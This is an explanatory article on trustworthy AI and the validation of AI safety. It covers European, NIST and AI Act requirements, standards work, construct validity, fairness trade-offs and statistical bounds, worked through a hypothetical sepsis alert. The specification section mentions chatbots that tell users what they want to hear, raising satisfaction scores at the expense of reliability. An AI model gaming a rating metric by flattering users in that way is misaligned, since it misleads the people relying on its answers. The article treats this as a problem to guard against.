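# Trustworthy AI and the Validation of AI Safety

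## What trustworthy AI means and how safety validation fits in

Trustworthy AI is a framing in policy and engineering under which an artificial intelligence (AI) system must be lawful, ethical and robust, and its makers must be able to show that it is. Safety validation is the part of this work in which people gather evidence on how well a finished system, whatever method produced it, will perform in its intended use. Trustworthy AI also covers concerns other than safety, such as privacy and fairness. Makers of aircraft, drugs and cars had to validate the safety of their products long before anyone spoke of trustworthy AI.

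### A European term and its spread

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission asked it to write ethics guidelines and to recommend policies and investments. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published that December, gave trustworthy AI only two components, an ethical purpose and technical robustness, and included respect for the law under ethical purpose.

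The draft drew more than 500 comments. The group also met representatives of the member states and gathered views from a public forum with over 2,700 members, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019). The final version, published on 8 April 2019, made lawfulness a separate component. Under the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, meaning it respects all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, meaning it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social environment. The group broke these components down into seven requirements, and in July 2020 it added a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

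The social side of robustness is easy to overlook. Software can work exactly as its programmers intended and still do harm because the staff who use it misread its output or stop looking at it.

Other bodies took up the same vocabulary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, promotes five principles for trustworthy AI, which Tidjon and Khomh (2022) list in *Never trust, always verify*. The principles overlap heavily with the European requirements, and the OECD revised them in 2024. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) find a similar set of requirements in the framework, with more emphasis on systems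 being "valid and reliable". The NIST framework is also more of a working procedure. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) describes its four functions: govern how an organisation handles risk, map the context, measure the risks, and manage them in order of priority.

People agreed on the terms for trustworthy AI but not on what they meant. Tidjon and Khomh collected 100 documents on the subject from six continents, dated 2017 to 2022, and suspected from the variety of principles that policymakers understand trustworthiness in different ways.

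### Trustworthy and responsible

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues define trustworthy AI as a "paradigm" that covers every technical approach and tool for building, deploying and using safe, legal and ethical AI systems. This definition makes trustworthy AI a body of methods, so it makes sense to ask which of them a product's makers applied and with what result. The definition uses "safe" where the expert group used "robust", but the three European components still underlie it. Each component is necessary but none is sufficient, since a system can obey every law and still fail dangerously.

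The same researchers use "responsible AI" more narrowly, to mean a system that an auditor can examine and for which somebody is accountable, from design through use, under the rules of its field. Trustworthy AI provides the techniques (explainability, robustness, fairness measures), while responsible AI concerns the ethical and legal use of a particular system, including liability.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes responsible from trustworthy AI almost the other way round. It uses "responsible AI" for a company's internal processes, such as risk reviews, ethics boards and documentation, and "trustworthy AI" for effects in the world that an outsider can verify. The paper compares this to buying a car. A manufacturer may follow every good practice in the factory, but rather than take the dealer's word, buyers rely on safety standards,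 tests and a certificate that the car gets only if it passes. Accidents are also counted once the model is on the road. The paper further argues that internal processes are fragile, citing Meta, which disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft, which eliminated its Ethics & Society division.

The Digital Trust Council issued that paper to argue for independent certification, and defining "trustworthy" to include outside verification helps its case. The paper is still correct that a description of the steps a company took does not show how the product turned out.

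A third usage treats trustworthiness as one ingredient of responsible AI, alongside ethics, explainability, privacy and security. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) adopt it in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, after reviewing 254 papers from 2020 and 2021. Only five of those papers set out what defines responsible AI, and many authors used "responsible" and "trustworthy" interchangeably. Readers can therefore learn very little from the label on a product or policy. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues and Papakonstantinou and colleagues both demand evidence that outsiders can examine, but they disagree on whether that requirement belongs to "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI.

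### Trust, and deserving it

Göllner and colleagues quote a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will behave as expected and can be relied on to reach its goal. Tidjon and Khomh use a more precise definition, in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They name three grounds for trust between people, which are the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

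Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, which often differs from how much people actually trust a system. A nurse may trust a poor warning system because it happened to be right last week, or ignore a good one after a run of false alarms. Surveys measure how much people trust AI and the companies behind it. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of the American public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This result measures confidence in companies, not the error rate of any system. Validation tests whether a system deserves reliance, and people may or may not change how much they trust it in response.

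Some philosophers think the term "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people cannot trust AI in the full sense, because it has no feelings towards them and cannot be held responsible for letting them down. They can only rely on it, as they rely on a bridge. In his view, calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and deploy it, who can be responsible. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, raised a more political objection when the guidelines came out. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that if an unethical company or government uses a robust system, its unethical conduct simply becomes more effective. He accused industry of "ethics washing", or using talk about ethics as decoration and to delay binding rules.

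One reply accepts the critics' premise but changes the object of trust. On this view, "trustworthy AI" means trustworthy arrangements for designing, using and overseeing AI, and the people and institutions in those arrangements are proper objects of trust. Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues reject the premise in a 2024 defence of the term. They argue that trustworthiness need not be defined the same way for a machine as for a person, and that for a machine it can consist of reliability together with morally significant features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

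Zanotti's reply is enough to defend the word, but it does less to answer Metzinger, who worries about who holds the system and what for. Testing software can measure its reliability but not its owner's intentions, so evidence about the organisation has to come from elsewhere. For the same reason, some organisations prefer to do without trust altogether. Tidjon and Khomh describe this "zero-trust" approach, which comes from computer security. Nobody gets access on the strength of reputation, and checks continue for as long as the parties deal with each other. For AI, this means verifying a system continually while it is in use, at a continuing cost. Some trust is still needed, because most people who depend on a system cannot run the checks themselves and have to rely on whoever does.

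### Models, systems and four kinds of data

A hospital might want an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Programmers could write the rules by hand, but today they more often use machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a statistical model from past patient records. The model turns a new patient's measurements into a risk score.

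The model only turns measurements into a score. The system is everything that has to work for that score to help a patient, including the feed of laboratory results, the threshold above which the alert fires, the screen that displays it, and the nurse and doctor who respond. Levene and colleagues, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, give the example of diagnostic imaging, where a doctor may still have to confirm the software's result and may know things from the patient's history that the software lacks. A claim about the model is therefore weaker than a claim about the system, and much published evidence on AI is about models.

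Machine learning also changes what an error means. Levene and colleagues observe that a program that sorts numbers has a bug if it puts two of them in the wrong order, because there is only one correct result. A learned model will get some cases wrong even when its code has no faults, so developers judge it by asking how often it is wrong, on which cases, and how sure they are of the answers.

To answer that, developers divide their records by purpose.

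| Data | What people do with it | In the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fit the model to it | Past hospital stays, each with a note of whether the patient developed sepsis |
| Tuning data | Choose between models or settings during development | Other stays, on which the team compares several candidate models |
| Calibration data | Set a threshold or an error margin after training | Stays from which the team works out the score at which the alert should fire |
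| Test data | Measure the model, and make no choices with it | Stays that nobody touches until model and threshold are final |

Machine-learning practitioners often call the data they use to tune a model a "validation set". This usage is unrelated to validation in the safety sense, and it regularly confuses engineers from other fields.

### Specify, validate, design, verify

Safety engineers follow a standard order of work that also applies to AI. They first specify what the system must and must not do. Next they validate the specification, which means asking whether a system with those properties would serve the people it is for. They then design and build the system, and finally verify that it meets the specification.

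The specification for the sepsis alert might require it to fire for a stated share of the patients who develop sepsis and to stay below a stated number of false alarms. If an alert counts as a success even when the doctor has already ordered antibiotics, a system could meet the specification and help nobody. Verification would not reveal the fault, because the system does meet its specification. Somebody who knows the ward has to notice that the requirements are wrong. Chatbots have a similar problem in practice. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a tendency to tell users what they want to hear raises satisfaction scores but makes the answers less reliable. If a developer specified only that "users rate the answers highly", a chatbot could meet that specification by flattering users at the expense of reliability.

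Validation happens again at the end, when the finished system can be observed. It uses evidence to show whether the system is fit for its intended use, in its particular setting and with its particular users. Verification checks the system against its written specification. Levene and colleagues divide the terms a little differently, tying verification to the model's design and validation to its evaluation and the conditions it must meet before deployment.

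Nobody can judge whether an AI system is fit for use until someone has described that use in writing. Engineers of self-driving cars call this description the operational design domain. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues extend the idea to AI in general, where it covers the place, the users, the sources of data, the task, and the technical limits within which a system should work. For example, validating an alert for adults on general wards provides no evidence about how it works for newborns.

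### Making a system good and showing how good it is

Developers use training methods to try to make a system good. Those working on the alert may collect more records or choose a better algorithm, and those working on a chatbot may train it to refuse dangerous requests. These steps give reason to hope that the system is good. Validation shows how good it actually is, and does not require knowing how it was built. A short formula with a dozen inputs and a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers can be given the same test on the same patients and judged only by their results.

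A safety check works only if it is at least partly separate from the model's training. The separation can be made in three places, and the most familiar is the data. A model may do well on its training records because it has in effect memorised them, so the team tests it on held-out data from other patients. Tidjon and Khomh warn that good results on held-out data do not by themselves justify trusting a model in a sensitive application or show that it will cope with real-world conditions.

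Validation can also use a different method from the one used to build the model. Suppose the training data labels a patient as having sepsis whenever the billing department entered the code for it. A test that uses the same codes will repeat their mistakes, even on new patients. Doctors who read the charts and make their own diagnoses would catch those mistakes. A deliberate search for failures, or a mathematical proof about the model's behaviour, differs even more from the procedure that produced the model.

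Finally, developers have deadlines to meet and hopes for their product, and they know which tests it will pass. The expert group's 2020 checklist leaves the assessment to those who build or use the system, whereas Papakonstantinou and colleagues want independent assessors. Their argument does not require anyone to be dishonest. If buyers cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one that makes the same claims, they will discount the claims of both, and the careful firm will gain nothing from its extra work.

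None of these separations is permanent. When validation finds a fault, the developers change the model, and the evidence already gathered describes the old version. Levene and colleagues point out that some models also keep learning from new data after deployment and may start responding differently to the same input, even though nobody has decided to release a new version. Having one separation also doesn't guarantee the others. A hospital's own staff, using untouched records and doctors who read the charts, have separate data and a separate method, and can learn a lot about their alert. An outside auditor who reruns the developer's script on the developer's training records is independent of the developer but has neither separate data nor a separate method.

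## What the requirements are and how they become testable claims

People who validate an AI system need a written requirement to check it against. Policymakers have published several lists of requirements for trustworthy systems, but most of the entries are single words such as "safe", "fair" or "transparent". Before anyone can test a system against one of these words, somebody has to turn it into a claim that evidence could show to be false. That takes a series of choices, most of which the lists don't specify.

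### Three lists

The seven requirements in the Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines are the oldest of the three lists compared here. The group's 2020 checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), turns each requirement into questions that developers answer about their own system. On accuracy, developers have to consider whether wrong outputs could do serious damage and say whether they monitor and document the system's accuracy. None of the questions specifies a minimum acceptable accuracy.

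NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six, because a system that gives wrong answers is not useful, even if it protects privacy and is well explained. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding law. Its Articles 9 to 15 apply to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A sepsis alert would probably qualify as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it (here the hospital).

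| 2019 guidelines | NIST framework | AI Act | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Risk management (Art. 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Tests, once somebody has set a limit |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Bias in the data (Art. 10) | Tests by group, after a judgement on what should be equal |
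| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Data governance (Art. 10) | Tests of the data, and rules on who may use it |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Technical documentation (Art. 11); logs (Art. 12); information for deployers (Art. 13) | Inspection, and trials with users |
| Human agency and oversight | No separate entry | Human oversight (Art. 14) | Trials with the staff who use the system |
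| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Documentation (Art. 11) and logs (Art. 12) | A process with named people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate entry | No separate entry | Judgement |

The lists overlap most on accuracy, robustness and security, which engineers already had methods to measure. They diverge on the social requirements. Only the 2019 guidelines, which were never enforceable law, list a system's effect on society at large as a separate requirement.

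### What a test can settle

Logging is about the easiest requirement to test. Under a draft European standard, listed as iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a system must be able to record events automatically so that an authority can later reconstruct how it operated. A tester can trigger an event and look for it in the log. If a hazardous situation would cause irreversible harm, the provider must also keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and find its cause. An inspector can check this just as directly.

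Accuracy takes more work to turn into a testable claim, because a test result, such as the share of sepsis cases that an alert missed, does not by itself show whether the alert is accurate enough. NIST recommends that people use judgement to choose both the measures and the thresholds.

Researchers disagree even about how to measure the quality of explanations. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that a diagnosis is either correct or incorrect, and that testers have widely agreed measures of performance. But two clinicians can read the same explanation of that diagnosis and disagree about whether it is sound. Researchers can still test whether explanations help, for example by counting how many of the system's mistakes clinicians catch with and without them, though the result depends as much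 on those clinicians as on the software.

Human oversight is partly testable too. It is easy to check that a nurse can dismiss an alert, but only a trial with real staff at their normal workload can show whether nurses dismiss false alerts and act on correct ones. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accordingly calls for providers to test how well their oversight measures prevent harm, with human participants where necessary.

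Accountability and risk management are mostly processes, so an auditor can check them by reading the files, asking who signed them, and finding out whether that person had the power to stop a release. A hospital still has to judge whether to buy an alert at all or spend the money on another nurse, and it can't derive the answer from any property of the software.

A good result on one requirement cannot make up for a failure on another. For example, a sepsis alert that never leaks a record is still bad if it misses half the patients with sepsis. NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a good reason to distrust any single trust score that averages over the requirements.

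### The state of the European standards

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission cites the standards it approves in the EU's Official Journal. It explains that providers who follow a cited standard have a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that a provider's product breaks the law. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. A joint committee of two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, has worked on AI standards since June 2021.

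The committee has finished one standard that supports the Act, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first to appear. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. A quality management system consists of a company's procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. Good procedures make a bad product less likely, but auditing them doesn't show how many patients the alert misses.

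CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of the standard prEN 18228, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers must identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. They also need a written test plan that states the objectives, means and schedule. Separate clauses cover testing in real-world conditions and reporting the results.

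Accuracy and robustness belong to another draft, prEN 18229, whose parts have been renumbered, so older articles can mislead readers. The committee first planned two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness, but has since divided them further. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entries in the German standards catalogue show both projects as begun on 4 August 2026. Part 1 had already gone out for public comment in May, so the two parts that matter most to testers are behind it.

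The JRC brief sets out what the accuracy and robustness parts should require. Providers would have to choose accuracy measures and thresholds, show that their choices are appropriate and effective for the purposes of the Act, measure reliably, and document the evidence in enough detail for someone else to assess it. They would also have to test how the system handles errors, faults and inconsistencies in its surroundings, under stated technical conditions. For the sepsis alert, this could mean feeding it late laboratory results or a blood pressure typed into the wrong field. JRC did not think a general standard could prescribe measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. The abstract of the accuracy draft in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* is consistent with this view, describing the document as "not specific to any particular sector". A hospital is therefore unlikely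 to find a permitted miss rate for a sepsis alert in that document.

Some drafts are more specific. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* entry describes a computer vision document that sets requirements for how testers implement each measure. This is useful because two laboratories can report different accuracy for the same system if they count partial matches differently.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* set a target of finishing the whole set of standards by the end of 2026. That now looks optimistic, as iTeh Standards lists the logging part for publication in May 2027. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them.

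### From "safe and accurate" to a claim

If the maker of the sepsis alert tells a hospital only that the alert is "safe and accurate", the hospital cannot test the claim, because the maker could defend it whatever happened on the wards. A testable claim has to state what the alert is for, where it works, what counts as an error, how many errors are too many, for whom the claim holds, and how certain it is.

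The first thing to establish is the intended purpose, which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company therefore cannot describe its alert as a modest aid in the manual if its brochure says the alert can replace the night nurse. The invented alert is meant only to prompt staff to examine an adult ward patient who may be developing sepsis, not to rule sepsis out. Nurses may still come to assume that a patient without an alert does not have sepsis, and the provider has to plan for this too, because the Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

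The operational design domain for the alert is adult patients on the general wards of a hospital whose staff routinely chart vital signs and send off blood tests. It excludes intensive care, maternity and children's wards. Each condition should be checkable at the time. The computer can read a patient's age and ward from the record, but a condition such as "patients with typical symptoms" would lead to arguments afterwards about whether a missed patient had counted.

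How the provider draws this boundary affects the test results. Patients recovering from surgery often have a fast pulse and a raised temperature without having sepsis, so an alert that excludes them will look better in tests but be less useful to a hospital with many surgical patients. A provider can honestly claim a narrow domain as long as buyers can see it and staff switch the alert off outside it. Providers of systems built on general-purpose models, such as chatbots, also have to state the purpose and conditions of the product they are selling, though they are tempted to leave the domain open because the model will respond to almost anything. The JRC expects the standards to cover high-risk systems that contain such models.

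The provider then picks a measure. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the alert classifies correctly, is a poor choice for a rare condition. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, an alert that never fires is 98% accurate. The miss rate is more informative. It is the share of patients who develop sepsis for whom the alert did not fire before a doctor ordered treatment. An alert that fires for everyone can easily have a low miss rate, so a full specification also limits false alarms.

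The measure also needs a limit, which for the invented alert is 20% of sepsis patients missed. This overall figure can hide a group for whom the alert works poorly. Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the alert misses 15% of a majority group of 900 and 60% of a minority group of 100. It then misses 135 and 60 patients, or 19.5% of the total, and passes. NIST therefore suggests breaking accuracy results down by segment of the data, and Article 13 requires providers, where appropriate, to tell deployers how the system performs for particular groups. Each group result needs enough patients, so a team has to decide in advance which groups to examine.

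The last element is confidence. A test covers a sample of patients, and a poor alert can get through by luck if the sample happens to contain easy cases. With 95% confidence, an alert whose true miss rate is above 20% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The whole claim then reads:

> Among adult patients on general wards who develop sepsis, the alert misses at most 20%, with 95% confidence.

This claim is much narrower than "safe and accurate". It doesn't cover false alarms, what the nurses do next, or whether patients live longer. But a hospital can find out whether the claim is false and see which further claims it should ask for.

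### Does the record measure sepsis?

The claim depends on knowing which patients developed sepsis. No single laboratory result shows this, so a computer has to infer it from what staff recorded.

Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts like intelligence or poverty, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a concept a construct, and a measurement has construct validity if it captures the construct. This differs from validation in the safety sense, but a test that lacks construct validity can do little to validate safety. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea into machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many disputes about unfair algorithms are about a mismatch between the construct and what developers measured. One of their examples is an American system that selected patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to predict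 need, but they trained it on the cost of patients' care. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, the system underrated Black patients' need.

Jacobs and Wallach list several kinds of evidence on construct validity, most of which apply directly to the sepsis label. Content validity concerns whether the label covers the whole condition. Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same thing, such as a diagnosis by doctors who read the full chart. Predictive validity concerns whether patients with the label go on to have the outcomes expected of sepsis, such as more deaths. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the measurement.

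The billing-code label has poor convergent validity. In 2017, Chanu Rhee and colleagues compared several ways of finding sepsis in American hospital records against doctors' chart reviews. Explicit sepsis codes identified only about 32% of the cases, while criteria based on clinical data identified about 70%. Testing the alert against the codes could therefore greatly understate its miss rate. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and the codes record 320 of them, mostly the obvious cases. If the alert misses 15% of those 320 (48 patients) and half of the other 680 (340 patients), a test against the codes would give a miss rate of 15%, while the true rate would be 39%.

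Clinical criteria are better but also miss some patients. Researchers usually look for a suspected infection together with a worsening score for organ function, and they infer the suspicion from a doctor's orders for antibiotics and cultures. If no doctor suspected an infection, the patient gets no label, so the test leaves out the patients an alert could help most.

Wallach and co-authors extended the argument to generative AI in a 2025 position paper that describes evaluation as a social science measurement problem. They separate four levels, which for sepsis would be the broad idea that doctors share, a precise written definition, the procedure that applies the definition to a record, and the resulting yes or no for each patient. In their view, evaluators of AI often jump from the broad idea straight to the procedure, as when they use a set of puzzles to measure "reasoning" although nobody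 has written down what reasoning is. The written definition matters because people with no training in machine learning can argue about it. A ward nurse who cannot review the code that computes the label can still say that the definition leaves out patients she would worry about.

Construct validity is a matter of degree, with no pass mark. Even if a hospital paid doctors to review every chart, they would still disagree on some. A sensible approach is for the team to have two or more doctors independently review a sample of charts, including charts without the label, and to report how often the recorded label was wrong.

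### Requirements that conflict

Improving a system on one requirement can make it worse on another. NIST gives the example of methods that protect privacy but reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which then affects decisions about fairness. It also mentions a possible conflict between accuracy and interpretability, though how often this occurs is open to dispute. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models that people can read often do as well as opaque ones on tabular data with meaningful columns. Developers should therefore try a simple model before claiming that a trade-off exists.

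Measures of fairness can conflict in a way that no better method can resolve unless it predicts perfectly. This conflict became well known through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that both statements could be true. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program whose high scores are equally reliable for each group cannot also have the same error rates for each.

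Her result links four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group who have the condition. The miss rate is the share of those people whom the system fails to flag. Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the condition, and the false-alarm rate is the share of people without it whom the system flags anyway. For every group:

false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

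The formula follows from counting alarms. The number of true alarms is the number of people with the condition times one minus the miss rate. Precision determines how many false alarms there are for each true one. Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of people without the condition gives the false alarm rate. The table applies the formula to two groups of 1,500 patients, both with a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.2. The base rates of 10% and 30% are much higher than on a typical ward, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

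| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 150 | 450 |
| Sepsis cases the alert catches | 120 | 360 |
| False alarms | 80 | 240 |
| Patients without sepsis | 1,350 | 1,050 |
| False-alarm rate | 5.9% | 22.9% |

The alert misses the same share of sepsis cases in both groups, and an alert is equally likely to be correct in either group. Yet patients without sepsis in group B are almost four times as likely to get a false alarm, which leads to blood tests and perhaps unnecessary antibiotics. A hospital could require the same false-alarm rate for both groups. If it also kept precision at 60%, the alert would have to miss 79% of the sepsis cases in group B. If it instead kept the miss rate at 20%, precision would have to be 85% in group B, against 60% in group A, and nurses would have reason to trust an alert less in group A.

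Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel objected in 2018 to treating such differences as unfairness. They argued that error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so a system that treats everyone at the same risk alike will usually show different error rates for different groups. This is a fair point about the alert. If group B consists of older patients who really do develop sepsis more often, they may gladly accept more false alarms. The objection is less convincing if the higher base rate comes from the way staff label patients, which is again a problem of construct validity.

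The formula holds even if the model's data omit the group, and Adel and colleagues note that complex models can infer race from details such as a person's neighbourhood. Once the base rates differ, the hospital has to decide which kind of equality matters most on its wards, because a requirement that the model be "fair" does not specify one. For sepsis there is a good case for choosing equal miss rates, since an untreated patient can die within days, but this is an argument about medicine and values.

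### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt raised a more basic objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024). They argue that the EU conflates whether an AI system is trustworthy with whether its risks are acceptable. Under the Act, a high-risk system may go on sale once it meets the requirements and the provider has judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the EU then presents the system as trustworthy. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and found the EU's idea of trust too simple and its ambitions oversold. People may distrust a system that complies with the law, or trust one that does not deserve it.

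Defenders of the Act can answer that it follows ordinary product-safety law, and with good reason. The draft standard on logging notes that product-safety standards define safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. No aircraft or medicine is free of risk, so regulators who demanded zero risk would have to ban everything. Regulators also cannot order people to trust a product, but they can make providers reduce the risks, document what remains and give an inspector something to check. On this reading, the law sets a minimum, and nobody should expect it to guarantee that public trust in each system matches what the system deserves.

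This answer is a good defence of the Act but a weaker defence of calling a compliant system "trustworthy". In the 2019 guidelines, that word also covered ethics and effects on society, and most of that is missing from Articles 9 to 15. If an alert conforms to the Act, somebody has judged its risks acceptable, and patients may reasonably want to know who did so and how they decided. A provider can make that question easier to answer by publishing the measured miss rate along with the limit, so that a hospital that wants a stricter limit can apply its own.

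### Who decides the limit

Under the current texts, the provider initially decides what level is acceptable. The Act refers only to an "appropriate" level, JRC expects the standards to regulate how providers choose their thresholds, and the draft on risk management lets the provider set the criteria for acceptable levels. Those criteria must be objective, and the provider must take account of the state of the art. But the maker of the alert knows roughly how well its product performs and has an interest in choosing a limit that the product will meet.

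The people who write the standards influence how much freedom providers get. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominate the work on AI standards. The European Commission replied that it checks finished standards against the law but has no power over their technical content, since standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the committee without a vote. The Commission had also told the group that it held no documents on which organisations the experts work for, and without that information outsiders can hardly test the complaint. CEN-CENELEC say that no European work on AI standards has ever had wider participation, and that small firms, academics and civil society take part. But their decision to hurry the work suggests narrower participation. They gave six delayed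 drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. They also agreed to skip the formal vote if the public consultation went well, in which case comments from that consultation would wait for the next edition.

In some industries, regulators set the threshold themselves. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can do this because airliners resemble one another and engineers have decades of accident records. AI products vary much more, which is a fair argument against a single threshold for all of them. The argument is weaker for one use, such as sepsis alerts, where a health regulator or medical society could reasonably set a threshold.

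Until somebody does, each hospital can work from its own situation. It can find out how many cases its staff now recognise late without any alert, because a 20% miss rate is an improvement on some wards and not on others. It can also decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad, and the model's risk scores are accurate, the alert should fire whenever the risk of sepsis exceeds 1 / (1 + *k*). With *k* at 9 the threshold is 10%, and with *k* at 19 it is 5%, which catches more patients and produces more false alarms. The hospital has to choose *k* itself. Doctors, patients and the nurses who deal with the alarms will probably give different values, and they should debate them before anyone looks at the results.

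Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that they defined beforehand. If a team finds that the alert missed 23% of cases and then decides that a limit of 25% is appropriate, it has described its product accurately but has not tested it against a predefined threshold.

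## Testing on data kept apart from training

Once the hospital has set its limit at 20%, it needs patients on whom to test the alert. If it picks them at random from the patients the alert is meant for, and their records were not used to build the alert, it can derive a performance guarantee from the number of missed cases with a short calculation that requires no other information about the model.

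### Why a fresh sample is enough

Once the developers have finished the model and set the threshold at which the alert fires, the alert either catches a given sepsis patient in time or misses that patient. It therefore has a true but unknown miss rate across all the sepsis patients in its operational design domain. If the hospital picks one of these patients at random, the chance of picking a missed one equals that rate. Over 200 independent picks, the number of misses behaves like the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is the true miss rate, regardless of how the model was built.

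The reasoning depends on the model being independent of the patients in the sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give this independence as the reason held-out data yield a valid estimate. Training records lack it because the training algorithm selected the model for its fit to those records, which a neural network can nearly memorise. When Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately trained networks on their own test data, every design scored between 98.9% and 100%. A model with 99% accuracy on its training data may therefore have almost any accuracy on new cases.

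The sampled cases also have to be independent of one another. If 200 hospital stays come from only 150 patients, a patient whose sepsis is hard to detect may count three or four times, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests.

### Two bounds on the miss rate

Suppose the alert misses 30 of the 200 sepsis cases in the test, or 15%. The hospital needs an upper limit on the true miss rate to allow for chance in the sample.

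Wassily Hoeffding published a simple one in 1963. If each of *n* independent cases gets a score between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed average by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). Setting this chance to δ and solving for *t* gives

upper limit = observed rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 200 cases, the margin is √(3.00 / 400), or 8.7 percentage points, and the upper limit is 23.7%. This bound does not let the hospital accept the claim that the alert misses at most 20%.

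Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson had worked out an exact method for yes-or-no outcomes in 1934. It uses the binomial formula for the chance of *i* misses in *n* cases, and looks for the true miss rate *p* at which a result this good would be just a 5% event:

Σ C(200, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(200 − *i*) = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to 30

The solution is about 19.8%, so the claim passes. An alert with a true miss rate of exactly 20% would miss 30 or fewer cases only about 4.3% of the time. With 31 misses, the limit would have been 20.3% and the claim would have failed.

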